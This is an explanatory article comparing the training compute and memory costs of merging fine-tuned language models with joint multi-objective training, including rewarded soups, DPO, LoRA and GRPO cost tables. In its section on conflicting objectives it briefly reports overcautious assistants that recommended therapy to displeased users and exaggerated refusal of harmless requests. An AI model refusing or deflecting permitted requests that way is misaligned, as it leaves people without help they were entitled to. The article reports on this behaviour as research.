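# The compute and memory cost of merging fine-tuned models for multi-objective alignment

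## Basic terms for objectives, joint training and merging

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network outputs. A large language model has billions of weights. A developer trains a few copies of one language model for different purposes, then averages the copies weight by weight or adds together the changes from each training run, with no further training afterward. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, say the merged model takes the same resources to run as any one of its constituents.

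Merging is used in alignment, the training that brings a model's behaviour into line with what people want from it. People want an assistant to help, and to do so without making things up or doing harm. A developer can train one model on all of these objectives together, or train one source model per objective (called an "expert" in much of the literature) and merge them. Merging has a reputation for needing fewer resources. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, introduces it as a "cost-effective alternative" to training on mixed data. However, merging can reduce some compute or memory requirements while increasing others.

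### Objectives that conflict

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because a single ranking cannot express both judgements when they conflict. The paper gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One answer ranks higher on helpfulness because it follows the instruction more completely and is better structured, but the other ranks higher on harmlessness because it refuses and mentions the legal risks.

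Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers; in another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers then trained models to predict which answer was better, using about 42,000 comparisons each time and varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored around 50%, so training for helpfulness alone had taught these models to rank harmful answers higher.

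Mixing the data fixed much of this, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues made the harmlessness data count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (another word for weights) but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Not every pair of objectives conflicts. Large models trained on a mixture that also included summarisation data did equally well on both.

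At an earlier stage of the same project, too much weight on harmlessness led many of the assistants to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) still lists exaggerated refusal of harmless requests as a possible side effect of stronger safety training.

Newer evidence also suggests that training on both objectives at once loses some of what separate training achieves. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small models to judge answers, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialists judged correctly, the mixed model also got an average of 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a demanding comparison, because two specialists with opposite leanings will together get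 many items right. The models also came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues had already found that the conflict shrinks as models get larger. The result is a reason to take separate training seriously, but it doesn't prove that large models need it.

### Ways to train for an objective

The methods below usually start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers. They differ in where the training signal comes from, and so in how many networks a developer must keep in memory.

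In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their verdicts. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. The probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

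$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Once the reward model fits the human choices, the language model $\pi$ (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adds a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. A PPO run can therefore involve four networks: policy, reference, reward model and value model. It also has to generate new text throughout training, which is slow.

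Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the reward model by algebra. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Human choices depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels and the loss needs nothing but the two language models:

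$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, using a fixed dataset of comparisons and without generating text. In the original experiments, which used models with up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat PPO on the tasks tested.

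Some objectives can be scored without human judgment. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. As *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out, this removes the stage of training a reward model, though the policy still has to generate answers. RLVR suits mathematics and instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. It is a poor fit for harmlessness because no short program can determine whether an answer is harmful.

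A developer must also decide how many weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to some of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the new matrix as $W_0 + BA$, where $W_0$ is $d \times k$, $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, $W_0$ holds about 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at $r = 4$ together hold about 98,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted models with one shared copy of the original would take 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

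The saving in computation is much smaller, because every training example must still pass through all the frozen weights. In the GPT-3 test, throughput rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens (word pieces) per second per processor, so the same work took about a quarter less time. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing later experiments by the company Thinking Machines, estimates that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

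Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* concludes that adapters have enough capacity for the datasets typical of this stage of training, though not for very large ones. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. However, the two methods can produce different weights even when they perform equally well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave very different structures in the weight matrices, which could matter for a technique that does arithmetic on those matrices.

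### Joint training and the Pareto front

Joint training means one fine-tuning run on all the objectives. In its mixed-data form, a developer pools the datasets and either chooses how much of each to include or weights the losses, as Bai and colleagues did with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$. Yang and colleagues object that finding good mixtures takes expert knowledge and computation, and that training signals from different objectives may conflict.

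The other form combines rewards. In the standard version, described in *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), reinforcement learning maximises a weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$ of the separate rewards, with non-negative weights $\mu_i$ that add up to one. If the rewards come from reward models, the joint run must score each answer with all of them. With either form, the developer chooses a trade-off before training starts, and anyone who later wants a more cautious assistant has to change the weights and train again.

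The Pareto front is the set of models for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose three models score (8, 3), (6, 6) and (5, 5) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is not on the front, because the second beats it on both objectives. The first is more helpful and the second is more harmless, so the choice between them depends on how much one values each objective. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, because better data or a better algorithm could always move it. Rame and colleagues therefore compare fronts under one shared training procedure, and a claim that a merged model is "Pareto-optimal" holds only relative to such a procedure.

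### Task vectors and the simplest merge

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the list of all the weights of the base model and $\theta_i$ for those of source model $i$. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference $\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$ a task vector: it records what fine-tuning changed. (With LoRA, the product $BA$ already is that difference for each adapted matrix.) The simplest merge adds scaled task vectors back to the base:

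$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ are the mixing weights. Here is the calculation for two source models with three weights each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Helpful source model | 1.4 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Harmless source model | 1.0 | 0.9 | −2.2 |
| Helpful task vector | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
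| Harmless task vector | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Merge with λ = 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Merge with λ = 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −1.75 |
| Merge with λ = 1 and 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

For example, the third weight of the even merge is −2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −1.9. When the mixing weights add up to one, the base model cancels out and the merge is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models, $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$. A rewarded soup is a weighted average of models trained with reinforcement learning on different rewards.

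In the table, only the helpful run changed weight 1, and the even average loses half of that change. Task arithmetic doesn't require the mixing weights to add up to one, so a developer can set both to 1 and keep the full changes to weights 1 and 2. But if both runs had raised the same weight by 0.4, the sum would raise it by 0.8, more than either run did. The two runs changed weight 3 in opposite directions, so any merged value is a compromise.

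Whoever merges the models has to choose the mixing weights by trial. Ilharco and colleagues scale the sum of task vectors by a single factor, which they choose on held-out data. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives each task its own factor, which leaves more settings to search. More elaborate rules, such as TIES and DARE, discard part of each task vector before adding them together.

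According to Song and Zheng, fine-tuning models from a shared base model keeps their units in matching order and moves the weights only a little, so models on the straight line between two source models tend to keep working, a property called linear mode connectivity. By contrast, averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that performs badly, because their units are in unrelated orders. In the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues on image classifiers, merging two models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Those tasks, such as reading traffic signs and recognising satellite images, do not conflict in the way that helpfulness and harmlessness can.

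### What "cheap" can mean

A developer who merges models may have to pay for any of the following:

- training the source models, which people usually count in GPU-hours (one graphics processor in use for one hour), plus the preference data and reward models behind each run
- the merge itself, meaning the arithmetic and the memory to hold the weights while it runs
- choosing and testing the mixing weights, since each candidate merge has to answer test prompts and something has to score the answers
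- storage of the source models or adapters, for as long as anyone may want a different mix
- serving, the memory and computation that go into answering users.

Joint training has most of these compute and memory requirements too, in different proportions. Its weights $\mu_i$ also need choosing, and testing a new set requires another training run. Rame and colleagues correctly stress that a rewarded soup can change its trade-off "without additional training", but their recipe still samples many sets of mixing weights and evaluates each resulting model on validation data.

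Which compute and memory requirements matter depends on how many trade-offs a developer wants. Rame and colleagues consider a developer who wants many, perhaps one for each group of users, and who would otherwise need a separate joint run for nearly every one. A company that wants to ship one assistant with one fixed balance may need only a single joint run if it doesn't merge.

The cost of merging also depends on whether the buyer already has suitable source models or can download them. Anyone can download fine-tuned models that others have paid to train. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, found 427 compatible versions of T5-base, a small text model, on the public repository Hugging Face Hub. A buyer who can use such models pays nothing for training, and one who kept suitable models from earlier projects has already paid for it. A buyer who starts from the base model and wants one trade-off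 between two objectives must pay for two source runs before merging.

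## The claimed saving of a few training runs instead of many

For a developer who wants many trade-offs, Rame and colleagues make the case for rewarded soups in four steps:

1. Users want different trade-offs, and the developer rarely knows them before training, so a range of models is better than a single compromise.
2. Joint training yields one trade-off per run, so covering the range takes $M$ runs with different reward weights, and the developer has to keep all $M$ models.
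3. Source models that start from one base and train on different rewards stay linearly connected, so averages of their weights also work.
4. The developer can therefore train $N$ source models, one per reward, and reach the trade-offs in between by changing the mixing weights. $N$ runs replace $M$, and $M$ is far larger than $N$.

How much merging saves depends on how many trade-offs users need and whether each would otherwise require its own joint training run. The saving is useful only if the averaged models are good enough.

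### Counting the runs

If the reward weights add up to one and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible settings: (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9), and so on up to (1, 0). With $N$ objectives and steps of $1/k$, the number of settings is $\binom{k+N-1}{N-1}$.

| Objectives | Source models | Joint runs, steps of 0.1 | Joint runs, steps of 0.25 | Joint runs, steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
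| 3 | 3 | 66 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 286 | 35 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,001 | 70 | 15 |

The corners of each grid, where one reward has all the weight, are the source models. With two objectives, the finest grid therefore takes nine more runs than the soup, and the coarsest takes one more. The gap is much wider for a developer who adds objectives over time. On a grid with steps of 0.1, going from three objectives to four takes 220 new joint runs, while a soup needs only one new source model. The old 66 joint runs cover only the settings where the new objective has no weight.

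Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, make a similar argument about preferences that a user either has or doesn't have. They took three dimensions with two opposite preferences each: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. Picking one preference from each dimension gives $2^3 = 8$ kinds of user, and six source models can serve all of them. Adding a sassy and a sarcastic tone gives $2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$ kinds of user for two more runs. Jang and colleagues put the growth at $O(2^n)$ for joint training and $O(n)$ for merging, with $n$ as the number of preferences. (The exponent should really be the number of dimensions, since six preferences made eight combinations and not 64.)

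However, the joint baseline was a single model, trained in one run on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. The number of combinations that this model may have to see during training grows exponentially, which could make the run longer, but it is still one run, compared with six for the soup. The two were also close in quality. Excluding ties, the soup won 53% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, while the joint model won 56% of those judged by crowdworkers. Both figures come from 50 prompts and a model with 7 billion parameters.

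The prompted model is a simple case of a preference-conditioned model, which takes the desired trade-off as an input. Such models weaken the premise that every trade-off needs its own training run. *UC-MOA* (2025) reports better Pareto fronts from a preference-conditioned model than from rewarded soups.

### When averaged weights keep working

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues defined linear mode connectivity in 2020 for a single measure of performance. In the version that *BUMP* (2026) gives, one takes two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ with about the same loss $\mathcal{L}$ (a measure of error) and computes the loss barrier between them:

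$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

The models are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero, meaning that no average of the two performs much worse than they do.

A rewarded soup needs a version for several rewards, because its source models score differently on each of them. Rame and colleagues state it as a working hypothesis. For every reward $R_k$ and all non-negative mixing weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to one,

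$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

Suppose one source model scores 8 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and the other scores 4 and 8. The model made by averaging their weights equally must then score at least 6 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness.

This connectivity hypothesis isn't enough to justify replacing joint training. A merged model with scores of 6 and 5 would satisfy it even if a joint run could reach 7 and 7. So Rame and colleagues add a Pareto hypothesis, that the set

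$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}$$

is a Pareto coverage set of the rewards. In other words, for every point on the Pareto front, some average of the source models has exactly those scores. This is a much stronger claim, and the whole exchange of $M$ runs for $N$ rests on it.

Both hypotheses depend on the shared base model, which Song and Zheng call the most important single factor. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that large networks may be easier to interpolate because they have more parameters than they need, but cautions that merging arbitrary fine-tuned models isn't guaranteed to be safe. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers can sometimes average independently trained networks too, if they first reorder the units of one to match the other. Fine-tuned copies of one base model don't need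 this reordering, though longer training could still make their weights diverge.

Models fine-tuned from a shared base may not always merge well. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between LoRA adapters from different training methods and measured the loss on correct answers to school mathematics problems. The loss changed steadily along two of the three paths. On the third, from the RIFT adapter to the DPO adapter, the paper reports a sharp barrier past the halfway point. This is weak evidence, since the three losses listed for that path (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) rise without a peak in between, and the measure also penalises the DPO model for writing longer solutions.

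### The proof and its setting

Rame and colleagues prove that the hypotheses approximately hold when each reward is a quadratic function of the weights. Any smooth reward looks roughly quadratic close to its peak, so the assumption is reasonable while the source models stay near one another. In the simplest case, each reward falls off equally in all directions from its own source model:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert^2.$$

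For any user who gives the rewards weights $\mu_i$, the soup with mixing weights $\lambda_i \propto \mu_i \eta_i$ is then exactly optimal. These mixing weights match the user's reward weights only if the curvatures $\eta_i$ are equal.

In the more general case, for two rewards, the curvature differs from one network weight to the next. The proof requires that the Hessians (the matrices of second derivatives) of both rewards be diagonal in a common basis. Each coordinate $j$ then has its own ideal mixing weight,

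$$\hat\lambda^j = \frac{\mu\,\eta_2^j}{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1^j + \mu\,\eta_2^j},$$

where $\mu$ is the user's preference for the second reward. A soup has to use one $\lambda$ for all coordinates, so it usually misses the optimum. Let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any coordinate, and let $\Delta$ be the reward that either objective loses when the other source model replaces its own. For a user who values both objectives equally, the bound on the soup's shortfall simplifies to

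$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}\right)^2 \Delta.$$

That is less than 3% of $\Delta$ when $\kappa = 2$ and about 17% when $\kappa = 10$. If the curvatures are identical, the shortfall is zero.

It is hard to tell which of these cases describes a language model. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each coordinate its own mixing weight, but say the key obstacle is estimating the curvatures in networks with billions of parameters. The setting also assumes much of what a sceptic would question. Quadratic rewards with a single peak are concave, and a concave function never falls below the straight line between two of its points, so the connectivity hypothesis follows. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) proves a related bound for models that generate motion, and it also assumes strongly concave rewards near the source models.

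### The experiments on LLaMA-7B

The evidence for language models comes from experiments on LLaMA-7B, which Rame and colleagues fine-tuned to follow instructions and then trained with PPO and LoRA. The tasks were summarising Reuters news, summarising Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. Each task had two reward models. The assistant task also had a version with four, for which they averaged four source models with equal weights.

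In every two-reward case, the soup's front lay above the straight line between the source models' scores, as the connectivity hypothesis requires. The front also passed through the point that a joint run on the average of the two rewards had reached. That single joint run was the only comparison in most tasks, for reasons of computing cost. Only the two summarisation tasks had a full set of joint runs, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a lower number is better:

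| Task | Rewarded soup | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Joint training did better on news, where the soup's area was about 8% larger (smaller is better), and the soup did better on Reddit by less than 1%. This is good evidence that two training runs can come close to many. But the results are from 2023, on a small model that wrote at most 32 tokens per answer.

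The rewards didn't conflict much either. Outside summarisation, all the reward models assessed whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training. Even the assistant task, whose prompts came from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, did not set a helpfulness reward against a harmlessness reward.

In Rame and colleagues' image experiments, soups did best relative to joint training when the rewards were similar. When the researchers combined two rewards for attractive images with one for avoiding unsafe content, joint training scored higher. The safety reward tended to favour lower-quality images, so this experiment is their closest to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They accept that soups will probably do worse with fully antagonistic rewards. The proof is consistent with this, because rewards that differ more are likely to have more different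 curvatures, which raises $\kappa$.

The joint runs used as the reference here all kept their reward weights fixed throughout training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusted the weights during training and got better Pareto fronts than with fixed weights, including with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. A soup that matches fixed-weight joint training may therefore still fall short of what joint training can do.

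### How many joint runs a developer would need

Rame and colleagues justify a fine grid by saying that a small change in preferences can change the best model a lot. Their image captioning results give some reason to doubt this, because the jointly trained models' scores followed smooth curves as the reward weights changed, much like the soups' scores. If neighbouring settings give similar models, a coarse grid is enough. With two objectives and steps of 0.25, every user's preferred weights are within 0.125 of a setting that has its own model, and the grid takes five training runs instead of eleven.

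Many products offer fewer choices than that. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Bing Copilot let users pick between accurate, balanced and creative modes. Building three such settings from two objectives would require three joint runs or two source models.

To quantify the saving, Rame and colleagues assumed that a user's preference was equally likely to fall anywhere between the two rewards. The soup could use the best of 11 mixing weights, and joint training could use the best of $M$ models. They found that $M$ had to be much larger than two before joint training matched the soup. But they averaged over every choice of $M$ settings from the grid, including choices that bunch all the models at one end. A developer with money for three runs would space them out, so the calculation probably overstates how many runs joint training needs.

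Rame and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the compute the joint baseline needs, but it contains no measured comparison of GPU-hours. They repeat there that a dense set of models takes many runs, and add that conflicting training signals can make joint training harder and that source runs can proceed in parallel without communication between servers. Joint runs with different reward weights don't depend on one another either, so running in parallel is less of an advantage than it seems. Separate source runs do help when the data for each objective must stay private, since no single run needs all of it.

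### Better models off the straight line

A developer can also interpolate between jointly trained models. Rame and colleagues tried this in captioning by adding a model trained on the even average of two rewards and interpolating between it and the two source models. This improved the front, which they acknowledge as a limitation of the Pareto hypothesis. The result also weakens the premise that joint training needs one run per trade-off, since a few joint runs plus interpolation can cover the range too.

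Xie and colleagues build their method on this idea. They illustrate the problem with two rewards that depend on only two numbers:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

The source models are at the two reward peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user who values both rewards equally, the best point is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. Using the user's preferences as mixing weights gives the even average of the models, (2, 0), which scores −3.5. Changing the weights to about 0.29 on the first model and 0.71 on the second raises the score to −2.86, recovering roughly 70% of the shortfall. No mixture of the two models can recover the rest, because the best point is not on the line between the peaks.

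Xie and colleagues instead train one model on a 60/40 mix of the two rewards and another on a 40/60 mix. The even average of those two models scores about −2.60, almost exactly the optimum, and the number of full runs is still two. To choose the mix in their experiments, they tried three candidates for a fifth of the training steps each, which increases training by up to 60%.

With Llama-2 7B, this raised the area under the helpfulness–harmlessness front, where higher is better, from 1.06 for a rewarded soup to 1.24. On a question-answering task with three objectives and a smaller model, T5-large, joint training beat the rewarded soup across the front, and the soup of mixed-reward models beat joint training. All of these scores came from automatic judges. Still, the results suggest that much of the saving comes from interpolation, and that training each source model on a single reward is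 not the best way to get it.

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) treats joint training and rewarded soups as two ends of a scale. Its method trains one model per reward, merges the models every $m$ steps and restarts them all from the merged weights. If $m = 1$, each model takes a single step before the merge, and the average of those steps equals one step on the weighted sum of the rewards, which is joint training. If $m$ equals the full length of training, the models merge only once, at the end, which produces a rewarded soup.

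On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the iterative method, which merged every 40 steps over 160 steps of training, scored 0.485 on average, compared with 0.473 for the soup and 0.453 for joint training. The soup's lead over joint training is hard to interpret because the soup's three source models each trained for as many steps as the one joint model, and Ghari and colleagues picked the best of seven sets of mixing weights. On a DNA design task, the soup and joint training tied at 0.567, and the iterative method reached 0.593.

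But the iterative method loses most of the saving. Ghari and colleagues assume that the developer knows the desired trade-off in advance, and each merge during training builds that trade-off into the weights. Changing the mixing weights afterwards would only move between models that split from the same merged model $m$ steps earlier. A developer with ten groups of users would probably have to run the whole procedure ten times, training a model for every reward each time.

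## The training bill when only one trade-off is wanted

A company that wants only one balance between objectives has to compare training several source models with a single joint run. Unless it already has suitable source models, merging can take more compute than joint training, and in most of the published measurements it does. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes soups as taking far less compute to train than "one policy per preference", which is hard to dispute when there are ten preferences.

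### Offline training

Methods such as DPO learn from a fixed dataset, so their cost is easy to estimate. Passing one token forward through a network takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass that computes the updates takes about four. Training a model with $P$ weights on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6PD$ operations. If a developer splits the dataset among $N$ source models, with $D_i$ tokens for model $i$, the total is

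$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} 6PD_i = 6P\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i = 6PD,$$

which is the cost of one joint run on all the data.

Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and the dataset holds 100,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, counting both answers. Joint training takes about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. If 60,000 comparisons concern helpfulness and 40,000 concern harmlessness, the two source runs take $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, for the same total. DPO also needs a forward pass through the reference model, at $2PD$, but the total for this pass is also the same whether training is joint or separate. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which lowers the factor from 6 to about 4 in both cases.

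Joint and separate training take the same compute only if each comparison serves one objective. If every pair of answers has a ranking for each of two objectives, as in *Safe RLHF*, a joint run can compute both losses from one pass over a pair, but two source runs must each process it, so separate training takes twice as much compute. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) lists training times that fit this pattern for reward models that steer a language model while it generates text. Training one adapter for both objectives took 1.6 hours on a single A100 processor, while training separate adapters took 1.6 hours each.

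### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, one token at a time. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) measured 730 GPU-hours for PPO on 100,000 samples, compared with 65 for offline training on the same number. The paper attributes the difference to the time spent generating answers and to processors sitting idle while one part of the system waits for another. Its PPO code was not fully optimised, so the gap is probably smaller today.

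The cost of a step now depends on how long the answers are and how long it takes to score them. A mathematics problem may need thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a program has to run before anyone knows whether it works. The number of steps isn't fixed by the size of the dataset either. A run stops when the developer judges that the model has improved enough, and if practice in one domain helps another, a joint run can stop early. Let $S_i$ be the number of steps for source model $i$, $\bar c$ the average cost of those steps, and $S_J$ and $c_J$ the corresponding figures for the joint run. Then

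$$\frac{\text{cost of joint run}}{\text{cost of source runs}} = \frac{S_J}{\sum_i S_i} \times \frac{c_J}{\bar c}.$$

Two studies from 2026 published enough detail to fill in this formula.

### Five domains on a 4-billion-parameter model

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. After a shared stage of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used verifiable rewards to train five source models, one each for mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools as an agent. They also trained one joint model on the pooled data. All six runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average, so it does not need PPO's value model. The researchers also combined the source models by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which trains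 one student to match the source models on answers the student generates.

| Run | Steps | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 4,782 | 12.0 |
| Coding | 400 | 6,404 | 16.0 |
| Science | 400 | 1,141 | 2.9 |
| Instruction following | 400 | 1,180 | 3.0 |
| Agent | 400 | 2,271 | 5.7 |
| All five source models | 2,000 | 15,779 | 7.9 |
| Joint training | 1,000 | 10,051 | 10.1 |
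| Distillation | 300 | 1,452 | 4.8 |

A coding step used more than five times as much compute as a science step, although both used 128 prompts with 16 answers each. The joint run's steps also used more compute than the average source step, by a factor of 1.27. Mathematics and coding, the two domains with the most compute per step, made up 47% of the pooled data but only 40% of the source models' steps, which explains less than a quarter of the difference. The rest may come from batches that have to wait for their longest answers. Joint training still used less compute overall because it took half as many steps ($0.5 \times 1.27 \approx 0.64$).

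According to the paper, joint training used 58.3% as many GPU-hours as separate training followed by merging (10,051 against 17,230). The larger total includes distillation, which a developer who merges the weights directly doesn't need. Without distillation, joint training used about 64% as many GPU-hours, which means the merged model took 57% more GPU-hours to train than the joint one.

Despite its extra cost, the joint model scored about the same as the alternatives. It averaged 61.2 across nine benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for the best weight merge, which used the TIES rule, and 61.6 for the distilled model. The researchers picked TIES from six merging rules using these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates its score.

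*To Mix or To Merge* also shortened each source run to 200 steps, so that the five together had as many steps as the joint run. Joint training then scored 4.15 points higher on average, with its largest leads on a mathematics competition (81.2 against 71.8) and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (61.2 against 53.4). The paper describes the two budgets as similar, but if GPU-hours per step stayed constant, the shortened source runs took about 7,900 GPU-hours and the joint run took 27% more, which probably explains some of its lead.

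The joint model had a serious weakness in judging its own reasoning. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct one. The joint model averaged 58.1, compared with 82.3 for the weight merge and 83.3 for the starting model. The researchers used only one wording of the question, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed it.

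### A second comparison at two sizes

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) covered the same five domains, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and from Qwen3-8B set to answer without extended reasoning. They trained each source model for 300 steps of GRPO, the joint model for 800 and the distilled student for 300, on 32 H20 GPUs. The joint data was 25% mathematics, 22% science, 22% code, 19% instruction following and 12% agent tasks.

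Wu and colleagues merged the models by adding the five task vectors and multiplying the sum by 0.6. Their cost table lists this as approximately zero GPU-hours, and they describe it as minutes of arithmetic. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. Each method's cost includes any source models it needs.

| | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: average | 4B: IFBench | 8B: GPU-hours | 8B: average | 8B: IFBench |
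|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 57.0 | 30.3 | – | 42.0 | 25.9 |
| Source models, each on its own domain | 5,220 | 63.9 | 49.0 | 4,670 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| Weight merge | 5,220 | 63.7 | 41.0 | 4,670 | 53.7 | 37.0 |
| Joint training | 3,042 | 62.3 | 39.8 | 3,138 | 54.6 | 37.9 |
| Distillation | 5,960 | 63.3 | 47.3 | 5,569 | 53.2 | 42.8 |

Joint training used 58% as much compute as training the source models at 4B and 67% as much at 8B. The jointly trained model scored 1.4 points lower than the merged model at 4B and 0.9 points higher at 8B. As in *To Mix or To Merge*, merging takes at least about 1.5 times as much compute to produce a model of roughly equal average quality.

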